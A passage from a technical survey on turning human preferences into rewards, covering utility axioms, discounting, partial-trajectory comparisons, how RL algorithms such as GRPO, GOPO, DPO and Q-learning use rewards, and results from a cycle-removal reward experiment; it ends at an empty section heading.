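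Memorylessness still allows the past to change how much the future matters. Suppose a hospital expects one vaccine shipment on Monday and one on Tuesday, and either may get lost. The first to arrive is worth 10, and a second adds only 5. An arrival on Tuesday is better than a loss whatever happened on Monday, but it matters half as much if Monday's shipment arrived. We can express this by giving each step a reward r and a multiplier m for everything after it:

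| Step | Reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's shipment arrives | 10 | 0.5 |
| Monday's shipment is lost | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday's shipment arrives | 10 | 1 |
| Tuesday's shipment is lost | 0 | 1 |

Two arrivals are worth 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, and one arrival is worth 10 on either day. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that the four axioms and memorylessness always lead to this form:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t) × u(h), with m(t) > 0

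The proof uses the uniqueness of a utility up to its zero point and unit. By memorylessness, u(h) and u(t, then h) rank all gambles over continuations h in the same way. Therefore u(t, then h) must equal m(t)u(h) + r(t), where m(t) is positive and neither m(t) nor r(t) depends on h.

Ordinary undiscounted returns have no multipliers, so they need a stronger axiom than memorylessness, called additivity. Memorylessness lets us swap one shared past for another when two gambles differ only in what follows it. Additivity also allows the swap when the gambles differ elsewhere, provided the past has the same probability in both.

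The hospital's preferences violate additivity. A coin flip between arrivals on both days and none is worth 7.5 on average, while a coin flip between Monday only and Tuesday only is worth 10. Both gambles give a 50% chance of an arrival on each day, so they must have the same expected sum of per-step rewards, with or without a fixed discount.

For the key step of the proof, take a continuation τ that isn't equivalent to nothing. A coin flip between τ and nothing is obviously as good as one between nothing and τ. Additivity allows us to put the step t in front of the first item in each:

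½(t, then τ) + ½(nothing) ≈ ½(t) + ½(τ)

Nothing has a utility of 0, so in utilities this becomes r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), which means that m(t) = 1.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an even stronger axiom for goals where only the result matters, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics. Under this axiom, the utility of a trajectory is the value of its last state minus the value of its first.

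### Temporal indifference and the Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues look for an axiom that covers discounted, episodic and average-reward problems together. Their temporal γ-indifference assigns each step t a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, and requires for all A and B:

1/(1 + γ(t)) × (t, then A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) × B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) × (t, then B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) × A

The sign ~ means the judge is indifferent. Under the axiom, putting t first multiplies the difference in value between A and B by γ(t). In the hospital example, let t be Monday's arrival, A Tuesday's arrival and B Tuesday's loss, with γ(t) = 0.5. The left side is worth ⅔ × 15 + ⅓ × 0 = 10, and the right side is worth ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 10 = 10.

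Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy the four axioms and this one if and only if a utility exists with

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

To prove that the axioms are sufficient, we let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. Multiplying both sides of the indifference by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), and we call u(t) the reward. Reversing the algebra proves the converse.

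The reward is unique up to a positive multiple. We can't add a constant to every step, as we could for the responses to one prompt, because histories may differ in length and a positive constant would favour longer ones.

These are the utilities that follow from each axiom:

| Added to the four axioms | Utility of step t followed by h |
|---|---|
| Nothing | any number for each trajectory |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0 |
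| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

Memorylessness and temporal indifference are nearly the same condition, except that memorylessness allows multipliers above 1 and temporal indifference allows a discount of 0 for steps after which nothing counts.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the rewards. For every step t, it considers the histories "t" and "t twice", finds the best and worst of all of these, and places each of the others by its break-even gamble between the two. The utility of "t twice" is r(t)(1 + γ(t)), so

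γ(t) = u(t twice) / u(t) − 1

For example, suppose a judge finds one delivery as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of two deliveries and a one-third chance of none. If two deliveries have a utility of 1 and none has a utility of 0, one delivery has a utility of ⅔, and its discount is 1/(⅔) − 1 = 0.5. If a step has zero reward, the formula divides by zero, and we need a different continuation to find the step's discount. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, but for some questions the judge may have to evaluate a sequence that repeats a step nobody could do twice in a row.

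Bowling and colleagues extend preferences over histories to policies by assuming that one policy is better than another if, from some time on, the judge always prefers the histories the first policy has produced. Abel and Ho call this a natural choice but only one of several. They compare rewards to the grammar of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they order everything the same way.

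### Rejecting the axioms

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to completeness because some values may be incomparable, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They advise researchers to notice what a scalar reward rules out and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. The linear test avoids part of the problem because it needs only the comparisons the judge is willing to make. But the resulting reward also ranks the pairs the judge declined to compare, so the agent will be trained on trade-offs the judge never made.

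Psychologists have also documented many ways in which people violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that irrational behaviour doesn't show that goals are irrational, because stating a goal is different from pursuing it well. That may be right about goals, but it doesn't help much here, because a reward learned from comparisons depends on how people actually choose.

Limits on expected outcomes can conflict with the independence axiom. Suppose a company wants the highest expected profit with at most 0.1 expected accidents. Plan A earns 1 with 0.1 accidents and plan B earns 3 with 0.2, so the company must choose A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the company carries out its chosen plan or does nothing. Both plans are now within the limit, and the company prefers B because it earns more. Maximizing expected utility cannot produce this reversal. One can see the reversal as a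 flaw in such goals or as a reason not to insist on independence, but in either case expected utility theory does not cover a goal with this kind of limit.

Absolute priorities, such as never risking a dangerous dose, violate continuity instead. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that without continuity, the reward for each step must be a list of numbers, compared in order of priority. If there is one outcome to avoid above all else, two numbers are enough, one for safety and one for everything else. The multiplier becomes a matrix that prevents lower priorities from affecting higher ones. As with the earlier whole-number safety levels, a large enough scalar penalty still gives the same best policy in a fixed environment with finitely many states and steps, but that penalty may be too small in another environment.

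The usual fixed discount is also an assumption. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis (2019) with showing that it can't capture all preferences that seem rational, and with arguing for discounts that depend on the state and action. The hospital is such a case. But the axioms exclude some familiar attitudes to time. Many people would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days would take the $100 immediately. Memorylessness rules out this reversal because both options begin with the same 100 days of waiting.

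### Adding memory to the state

If a goal depends on the past, we can put the relevant part of the past into the state. In the packing task, we split "dinner" into "dinner after fish" and "dinner after rice", and give a reward of 1 for choosing the other food. For the hospital, we record whether Monday's shipment arrived and reward Tuesday's arrival with 5 or 10 depending on that record, so we no longer need the multipliers.

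Acyclic preferences over finitely many finite trajectories can always be turned into a reward for each step if the state contains the whole history. We can give preferred trajectories higher scores, then reward only the last step of each trajectory with its score. A language model's state already contains the history, since the model reads the prompt and everything it has written so far. For language models, the conversion can therefore fail on such preferences only when the reward depends on less than the model reads, for example when a reward model scores each step of an argument without seeing the earlier ones.

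When the state is the full history, an agent can't apply what it learns in one history to another unless it generalises, and twenty steps with two actions each produce over a million histories. A small memory is often enough, such as a step counter for a task with a deadline. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops axioms for preferences that depend on the full history, as a basis for replacing that history with a smaller state. Abel and Ho point to work by Ávila Pires and others (2025) that adds a running total to the state, so the agent can aim for a return within a certain range.

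More memory doesn't repair violations of the other axioms. In an example like one from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. The designer values the average total minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first payoff always gives a total of 1 and scores 1. The second policy depends on the past, so no Markov reward on the original states can make it the only best one. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to a violation of temporal indifference and propose adding information to the state. With the first payoff in the state, a reward can produce this policy, but it can't reproduce the designer's whole ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. The designer prefers 1 to 0, yet a coin flip between them scores −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0.

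### Unfinished trajectories

Judges usually compare short clips rather than complete trajectories. The usual model assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward within it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people also consider what is likely to follow. A chess player who cares only about winning still prefers the clip in which the opponent loses a queen, because the loss makes winning more likely.

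Suppose a robot in a corridor gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a treasure four steps to its right. Clip A shows it taking one step left, and clip B shows it taking two steps right. Counting only the rewards so far, A is better, at −1 against −2. A judge who also counts the steps remaining to the treasure prefers B, because the totals are −1 − 5 = −6 for A and −2 − 2 = −4 for B. But a judge who wrongly believes that the corridor's left end leads straight to the treasure may think A needs only one more step, for a total of −2, and choose A.

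An earlier proposal by Knox and others scores each action by how far it falls short of the best available one. If the judge's beliefs are wrong and the learning system assumes they are right, it has to explain the choice of A some other way, and it concludes that the judge wants the robot to go left. Marklund and Van Roy instead fit two functions at once, a reward r for each step and a value V for the state in which the clip ends:

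score of a clip = sum of r over its steps + V(final state)

V captures the judge's beliefs about the future, correct or not, and training uses only r. They prove that if some reward expresses the judge's preferences over endless trajectories, and the judge compares clips by imagining how each would continue, then whenever r and V together match all the judge's comparisons, r expresses those preferences too. The imagined continuation must follow fixed probabilities, and its long-run behaviour must not depend on where the clip ended.

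The linear test extends to this case by adding the term V(final state of τ) − V(final state of τ′) to each inequality. A proof of failure must then balance the final states as well as the steps.

In a simulation, two artificial judges wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered their common reward from either judge's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-state clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was slower when expectations about the future had more weight, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the two values of V then cancel.

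Clips that start in the same state should also help, because subtracting the shared V(start) from both scores turns each into a sum of r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the state after the step. The added term V(s′) − V(s) is potential shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged even if the judge's beliefs are wrong, provided that there is no discounting, V is zero wherever a run really ends, and the learned reward may depend on s′.

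The artificial judges chose by exactly the formula that the method fits, so the simulation doesn't show that people choose this way. The separation also requires V to depend only on the final state. But a person who watches a robot blunder for ten seconds will probably expect more blunders than one who watches it move well to the same spot. If so, people's expectations depend on the whole clip, and part of those expectations will end up in the reward.

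## Which training algorithms can use such a reward?

Liu and colleagues write that their cycle-free rewards can "enhance any optimizer", but elsewhere in the paper they claim this only for group-based optimisers, of which they test two, GRPO and GSPO. The narrower claim is much easier to defend. Some algorithms need to know only which of two responses is better, but others add rewards up over many steps or compare them across prompts, and net wins within one group of responses can't be meaningfully added or compared in these ways.

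### REINFORCE and simple baselines

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, meaning one that adjusts the policy directly towards a higher expected reward. It samples a response y and changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(r(y) − b) × ∇ ln π(y)

The gradient ∇ ln π(y) is the direction that makes y more probable, and b is a baseline that doesn't depend on y. The baseline doesn't change the average update. The average of ∇ ln π(y) over the policy's own responses is Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the average update unchanged for the same reason.

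Adding a constant to every reward does change how noisy the updates are. Suppose a policy picks A or B with equal probability, the rewards are 1 and 0, and there is no baseline. The update to A's logit (the number the model converts into A's probability) is 0.5 when the policy samples A and 0 when it samples B, so the average is 0.25. If we add 100 to both rewards, the updates become 50.5 and −50. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation grows from 0.25 to 50.25, so we would need about 40,000 times as many samples for the same precision.

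The leave-one-out method reduces this noise by sampling K responses to each prompt and using the average reward of the other K − 1 as each response's baseline. Subtracting this baseline from a response's reward gives K/(K − 1) times the difference between that reward and the group mean, so a constant added to every reward cancels exactly. Multiplying all rewards by a number greater than 1 only makes the steps larger and weakens the relative penalty for leaving the original model. Changes that keep the order of the rewards but alter the relative sizes of the gaps between them do affect training, because the algorithm maximises the average reward.

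### PPO and its value function

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual algorithm in classic RLHF, gets its baseline from a value function, a learned model that predicts the reward from the prompt and the text written so far. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that a value function is poorly suited to Bradley-Terry rewards. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine that constant, but the value function still has to learn it. Two reward models that predict the same preferences can therefore lead to different policies.

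An exact value function would cancel the constant. Wu and colleagues show that with the policy's expected reward as the baseline, the gradient depends only on differences between the rewards of pairs of responses. In practice, the value function takes time to learn the constant. While its estimate for a prompt is too low, even poor responses seem better than expected. This adds noise and interferes with PPO's clipping, which limits how far each update can raise the probability of a response that seems good or lower that of one that seems bad. The constant doesn't change the best policy, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves, but it can change how close training gets to that policy.

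Wu and colleagues propose P3O, an algorithm that samples two responses per prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards, so it needs no value function.

### What group-relative training ignores

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also manages without a value function. For a group of responses to one prompt, it computes each response's advantage as

A(i) = (r(i) − mean) / standard deviation

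GSPO uses the same advantages as GRPO, so what follows applies to both. Both also correct for changes in the policy since the responses were sampled, but GRPO does this for each token and GSPO for each whole response.

Replacing every reward r in the group with a × r + b, where a is positive, leaves the advantages unchanged. The mean becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation becomes a × standard deviation, so subtracting the mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. No other change leaves all the advantages the same. Solving the advantage formula for the reward gives r(i) = standard deviation × A(i) + mean, so two sets of rewards with the same advantages can differ only in their mean and standard deviation.

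| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 102, 101, 100 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 1.41, −0.59, −0.82 |

All four rows rank the responses in the same order, but in the last row training discourages the middle response almost as strongly as the worst one. The order alone determines the advantages only in groups of two, where they are always 1 and −1.

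An order-consistent reward therefore doesn't determine a GRPO update until the spacing between rewards is set. Using net wins as the reward sets it by counting each response's wins minus its losses. In a complete ranking of four responses without ties, the net wins are always 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the advantages are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the responses are nearly identical or very different.

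### Small differences and tied groups

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group whose rewards differ the same total weight, which can inflate a trivial difference. Suppose a judge compares four responses, calls five of the six pairs ties and slightly prefers A to B in the sixth. The net wins are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. This one doubtful verdict gives A a larger advantage than it would get by winning all three of its comparisons in a complete ranking.

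*EFRame* (2025) describes the same effect in rewards that combine accuracy with a side goal such as brevity. When every response in a group is wrong, only their scores on the side goal differ, so training may encourage wrong answers because they are short. Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, leave out the division. Adding a constant to every reward still changes nothing in these variants, but larger gaps between rewards produce larger updates.

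If all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so every advantage is zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the reward then has no influence on the update, even if every response is unsafe, and only the penalty for moving away from the original model still affects it. Such groups are common when responses are graded only as pass or fail. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), 69% of 800 groups of four responses logged during one training run had equal rewards.

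One remedy is to filter out prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, as DAPO does, according to *GD²PO* (2026). *Gradient Starvation* instead measures each response against a fixed reference, so a group of entirely incorrect responses still produces an update.

Comparisons produce fewer tied groups, because a judge can often find a difference between two correct answers. But they don't show when a whole group is bad. *CoRPO* (2025) objects that GRPO encourages a failed response whenever it scores above the mean of a poor group. This seems too strong as a criticism of subtracting the mean, because baselines don't change the average update, and moving from terrible answers to merely bad ones raises the expected reward. The problem is more serious with rewards derived from comparisons, because they never mark an answer as a failure. If four answers about a drug dose are all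 dangerous, the least dangerous gets an advantage of 1.34, the same as the best of four good answers.

GRPO also depends heavily on the judge ranking responses correctly. *GRRM* (2026) points out that training reinforces a response only if its reward is above the group average, so a ranking error can push the policy in the wrong direction.

### When a score depends on the other samples

So far, each response has had its own reward, and the rest of the group has mattered only through the mean and standard deviation. Net wins and win rates, however, depend on which other responses are in the group. The same response gets 3 net wins in a group with three worse responses and −3 in a group with three better ones.

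Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what training does with such scores. Let own(y) be the reward that response y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward that the other responses in its group can expect when y is among them. Up to a positive factor, the average update is then the average of

(own(y) + α × ext(y)) × ∇ ln π(y)

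Maximising the group's average reward requires α = 1. α is 0 for REINFORCE with a baseline that doesn't depend on the group, and −1/(K − 1) for the leave-one-out method and for GRPO without the division, where K is the group size. Subtracting the group mean therefore credits a response for lowering the others' rewards, which is why Gao and colleagues call the result a tournament.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which is a problem if the reward includes a bonus for variety. With two responses, a bonus for being different is the same for both, so subtracting the mean removes it. GRPO keeps a third of the bonus's proper weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. In an experiment on matching the spread of human opinion, a model trained using GRPO with two responses per question ended further from the target than the untrained model.

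For win rates, we want a tournament. The win rates in a group of K always sum to K/2, so ext(y) = K/2 − own(y), and the weight on ∇ ln π(y) becomes (1 − α) × own(y) plus a constant. Every α below 1 therefore moves the policy in the same direction, towards responses that more often beat those of the current policy. When α is 1, the update vanishes, because the average win rate within a group is one half however good the responses are. Team-GRPO, the corrected algorithm that Gao and colleagues propose, sets α to 1, so on win rates it would give every response an advantage of exactly zero.

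When a policy is trained to beat its own responses, its target can change as it learns. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If the policy mostly answers A, training moves it towards C, then towards B, then back towards A. This can't happen if the win rates come from a Bradley-Terry reward, because the response with the highest reward then has the highest win rate against any policy.

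### Prompts, value functions and stored data

Within one group, these scores work well enough. The trouble starts when an algorithm compares scores from different groups.

The best of four bad answers to one prompt and the best of four excellent answers to another can both have 3 net wins. The average is zero on every prompt, so developers can't use it to tell whether the model is improving. The constant average also makes some refinements of GRPO pointless. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group's mean and standard deviation with running figures for each type of user. If a group has rewards of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that type of user has a running mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the advantages are −1, −1.5 and −2, where GRPO would give 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The personalized advantages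 are all negative because the whole group did worse than usual. With net wins, the running mean and the group mean are always zero, so the advantages can't reflect this. REINFORCE++, which keeps one running mean and standard deviation for all prompts, has the same limitation with net wins.

A value function trained on net wins would correctly predict a value of zero for every prompt. It could still learn which partial responses are likely to do well, but its target changes during training. Under Bradley-Terry, a response with a reward of 1 beats responses with a reward of 0 in 73% of comparisons. Once training has raised the competing responses' rewards to 2, the same response wins only 27%. The value function then has to learn a new prediction, although neither the response nor the judge has changed.

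Stored scores go out of date for the same reason. Combining two stored groups for one prompt can rank a poor response above a good one, because the best of four poor responses has a score of 3 and the worst of four good ones has −3. The verdicts remain valid, so storing them and recomputing the scores is safer. But two groups can share one scale only if some comparisons connect responses in one group to responses in the other.

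### Anchors and reward models

One remedy is to compare every response with the same anchors, such as a few responses from the original model, and use the fraction of anchors it beats as the reward. This reward depends only on the response, the anchors and the judge, so a value function can learn it and stored rewards stay valid. Its average starts near one half and can rise as the policy improves. Across prompts, it measures improvement over the original model rather than absolute quality. It is also coarse, and once the policy beats every anchor, all its responses get the same reward and GRPO gets no learning signal. Developers can then choose stronger anchors, but they must recompute the old scores because the reward has changed.

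The other remedy is to fit a reward model, which scores each response from the prompt and the text alone. Its scores don't change unless someone retrains it, so they work with stored data and value functions. The constant for each prompt remains arbitrary unless the developer adds a rule to set it, such as one Wu and colleagues mention, which makes the average reward for each prompt zero. That rule doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

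### Training on ranks alone

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, discard the sizes of the rewards on purpose. They argue that reward models trained on comparisons are better at ordering responses than at measuring the gaps between them. In a group of G responses, the one with rank ρ gets the advantage

2 − (ρ − 1) × 4/(G − 1)

The best response gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. Because only the ranking matters, changing the rewards without changing their order doesn't affect training. For example, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and rewards of 10, 1, 0 both lead to advantages of 2, 0, −2. The rule also keeps an outlier's advantage between −2 and 2, whereas under GRPO one extreme reward in a group of sixteen can have an advantage of up to 3.87.

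GOPO is similar to earlier practice. Net wins, like GOPO's advantages, are evenly spaced in a complete ranking without ties, so GRPO trained on net wins gives GOPO's advantages divided by a constant. In a group of four, GOPO's advantages are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, which are 1.49 times GRPO's. Choi and colleagues calculate that for a group of size G, GOPO's mean squared advantage is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), compared with 1 for GRPO. The constant is the square root of this ratio. In their own groups of eight, GOPO's advantages are typically 1.31 times as large as GRPO's. GOPO could therefore train faster partly because it takes bigger steps.

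Choi and colleagues give no rule for ties. Exact ties are rare with a reward model, but judges produce them often. If a program ranks eight equally good responses in an arbitrary order, GOPO strongly encourages one and strongly discourages another, while GRPO would do neither. Giving tied responses their average rank would solve this by making all eight advantages zero.

Using only ranks also has a cost when the sizes are known. Take the three strategies from Zhao and colleagues' example in the section on reward sizes, with the values given there. Suppose every group contains one response of each kind, and add up the advantages over the three questions:

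| Strategy | True total value | GOPO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| B | 1 | −2 | −2.00 |
| C | 2.7 | 0 | 1.78 |

GRPO with the true values favours C, the best strategy, while GOPO favours A. Ranks seem better when we have little reason to trust the gaps between values, as is often the case with Bradley-Terry rewards.

### DPO and other methods that fit pairs

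DPO doesn't need a scalar reward as input. For each pair, it minimises −ln σ(z), where

z = β ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π₀(l))

Here w is the preferred response, l is the other, and π₀ is the original model. DPO uses only the verdict, so a developer who already has scalar rewards can use them to choose w and l, but the rewards' sizes have no further effect. DPO also accepts inconsistent verdicts, such as those that form a cycle, and fits them as well as it can.

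Raheja and Pochhi compare several relatives of DPO. IPO (identity preference optimisation) minimises (z − 1)², so it stops widening the gap when z reaches 1, while DPO's loss keeps falling as z grows. SimPO drops the original model and uses the average log-probability per token, with a minimum margin between the two responses. Like DPO, both use only the verdict of each comparison. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs a label of "good" or "bad" for each single response. Comparisons don't supply a threshold between good and bad, and labelling every response with more wins than losses "good" would do so for some responses even in a group where all of them are bad.

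REBEL, another related algorithm, uses more of the information in the reward. It fits z to the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding a constant to both has no effect, but changing the difference does.

### Training on quantiles

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) argues that all methods that learn from pairs share a weakness. When both responses are better than what the model usually writes, training still discourages the worse one. Matrenok and colleagues propose training on single responses instead.

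At the penalised optimum described in the section on reward sizes, β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y) − β ln Z. DPO subtracts this equation for one response from the same equation for another, so Z cancels, but a method that trains on single responses needs the value of Z. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating Z reasonably well would take about 10⁴⁰ samples when rewards are normally distributed and β is 0.1.

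They therefore replace the reward with its quantile q(y), the share of the original model's responses to the prompt that score no higher than y. If exact ties are rare, the quantiles of the original model's own responses spread evenly between 0 and 1. Z then no longer depends on the prompt or the reward model:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

Training minimises the squared difference between q(y) − β ln Z and β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). With β at 0.1, the target probability is ten times the original for a response at the top of the distribution and about 7% of the original for the median response. Only responses above roughly the 77th percentile become more probable.

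Like the calibrated reward from the section on reward sizes, the quantile is unaffected by any change to the rewards that keeps their order. It is also suitable for stored data because it is a fixed function of the response. In their experiments, Matrenok and colleagues estimated it from 1 to 20 reference responses per prompt. With one reference, the estimated quantile is 0 or 1, and the method compares each response with a single anchor. The loss doesn't require a reward model, so a judge could compare responses with the references directly. The formula for Z doesn't hold if ties are common, so Matrenok and colleagues estimate Z directly for rewards with few possible values.

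Spacing rewards evenly, as the quantile does, is again a choice. For a class of increasing functions, transforming the quantile provably doesn't change the optimal policy if β is small enough, which fits the earlier result that only the order matters as the penalty approaches zero. But training may not reach the optimum, so the choice can still matter. In preliminary tests, the logarithm of the quantile worked slightly worse than the quantile itself.

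### Q-learning

Value-based methods place the heaviest demands on the reward. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step to a new state s′, it moves the estimate towards the target

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The target adds the current reward to later ones, so rewards from different states must be on the same scale. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number or applying potential shaping preserves the best policy, but other order-preserving changes may not. The robot from the section on reward sizes could stop at the door for 0.8 or reach the charger one step later for 1, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. If we raise 0.8 to 0.95, the order of the rewards is the same, but the robot should now stop at the door.

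Net wins within a group of actions can't provide such a scale, because the best action in a hopeless state gets the same score as the best action in a good one. Q-learning also commonly reuses stored steps, and their scores would go out of date. For a single choice with no later rewards, the order of the scores is enough to pick the best action if the scores come from a fixed function and the estimates are accurate.

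*Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Fang and Lan, 2026) also builds an acyclic graph during Q-learning, but for a different purpose. The method starts with an ordinary numerical reward. For each recorded step, it calculates the temporal-difference error, which is the target above minus the current estimate of the state's value. A positive error suggests that the estimate is too low. The method uses these errors to derive weighted comparisons between states that the model represents similarly, giving less weight to a step when the estimates for the next actions vary widely. It adds these comparisons to the graph as arrows, heaviest first, and skips any that would close a cycle. A penalty then pulls the value estimates towards the resulting order.

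Putting back any skipped arrow would create a cycle, but the program may discard more weight than necessary. Suppose D → A has a weight of 1, A → B and A → C have 0.9 each, and B → D and C → D have 0.8 each. The program keeps D → A and later skips both arrows into D, discarding a total weight of 1.6. Dropping only D → A would have broken both cycles and discarded a weight of 1.

Removing cycles is easier to justify here than with a judge. Every state has one true value, so a cycle can come only from errors in the estimates, whereas a judge's preferences may really be cyclic. But the method uses comparisons to improve value estimates for a reward it already has, so it doesn't show that Q-learning can use a reward derived from preferences.

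### Requirements by algorithm

The third column lists changes to the reward that don't affect training, except for the step size or amount of noise where noted. The last column shows whether the algorithm can use net wins calculated within each group.

| Algorithm | What it uses | Harmless changes | Net wins within a group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | each response's reward | a constant per prompt (changes the noise); one positive multiple for all prompts (changes the step size) | yes |
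| Leave-one-out | reward minus the average of the others | a constant per prompt; one positive multiple for all prompts (changes the step size) | yes |
| PPO | reward and a learned prediction of it | none exactly, until the prediction adapts | poorly, because the target moves |
| GRPO, GSPO | rewards standardised within the group | a constant and a positive multiple, which may differ between groups | yes |
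| GOPO | ranks within the group | any that keep the order | yes, with a rule for ties |
| DPO, IPO, SimPO | which response in a pair is better | any that keep the order | only to choose pairs within a group |
| REBEL | difference between two rewards | a constant per prompt | only for pairs within a group |
| KTO | a good or bad label | any that keep the labels | no, it needs a threshold |
| Quantile Reward Policy Optimization | rank against the original model's responses | any that keep the order, including the reference responses | no, it needs fixed references |
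| Q-learning | the reward of every step, added over time | one positive multiple everywhere and potential shaping (both keep the best policy) | no, it needs a common scale |

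## Do models train better on rewards made consistent?

In published experiments, models usually improve more when a judge compares their responses than when it scores each response separately. Removing cycles from the comparisons seems to add a smaller gain, but the experiments don't show whether that gain comes from removing the cycles or from how the programs count ties.

### The main experiment

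Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO on 1,000 user prompts from the WildChat dataset, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Their own method, Topological Consensus Rewards, deletes verdicts until no cycle remains and then counts net wins. They compared it with four other rewards:

- a score from 1 to 10 for each response
- evenly spaced rewards from a single ranking of the whole group
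- the win rate over all pairs, with any cycles left in (they credit this reward to *Pref-GRPO* (2025), which trains image generators)
- Elo ratings computed from all pairs

They trained five models with each reward, using different random seeds, and chose checkpoints on 200 further WildChat prompts. GPT-4.1 then judged the models on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them on WritingBench. Here are the averages, with the standard deviation across runs for Arena-Hard:

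| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B | MT-Bench turns 1 and 2, 14B | WritingBench, 14B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench turns 1 and 2, 8B | WritingBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 7.31, 6.74 | 7.95 | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 6.58, 5.64 | 7.65 |
| Separate scores | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 7.93, 7.39 | 8.12 | 50.2 ± 1.1 | 7.32, 6.43 | 7.86 |
| Group ranking | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 7.33, 7.44 | 8.24 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 7.38, 6.61 | 8.11 |
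| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 7.58, 7.10 | 8.44 | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 6.89, 6.66 | 8.39 |
| Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 7.87, 6.79 | 8.32 | 50.9 ± 1.5 | 7.31, 6.63 | 8.19 |
| Cycles removed | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 8.06, 7.54 | 8.56 | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 7.46, 6.79 | 8.37 |

Removing cycles gave the best result in every column except the last. Arena-Hard also has separate scores for code, maths and writing, and with those included, the method came first on ten of fourteen measures. Its weakest result was in maths with the smaller model, where the score fell from 46.2 before training to 46.0.

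On Arena-Hard, the larger model's lead over the win-rate method was 1.3 points. With five runs of each method, the standard error is about 0.67, so a 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.8. The smaller model's lead was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.57. Liu and colleagues mention t-tests with a correction for multiple comparisons but report no p-values. We calculate a p-value of about 0.09 for the 1.3-point lead before any correction. Five runs of each method can reliably detect only differences of about two points or more.

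The leads of 0.48 and 0.57 on the first turn of MT-Bench are about seven standard errors, so differences between seeds don't explain them. But separate scores also beat win rate there with both models, although they did worse on Arena-Hard. Higher MT-Bench scores may therefore reflect something other than consistent rewards.

### How many rewards did the deletion change?

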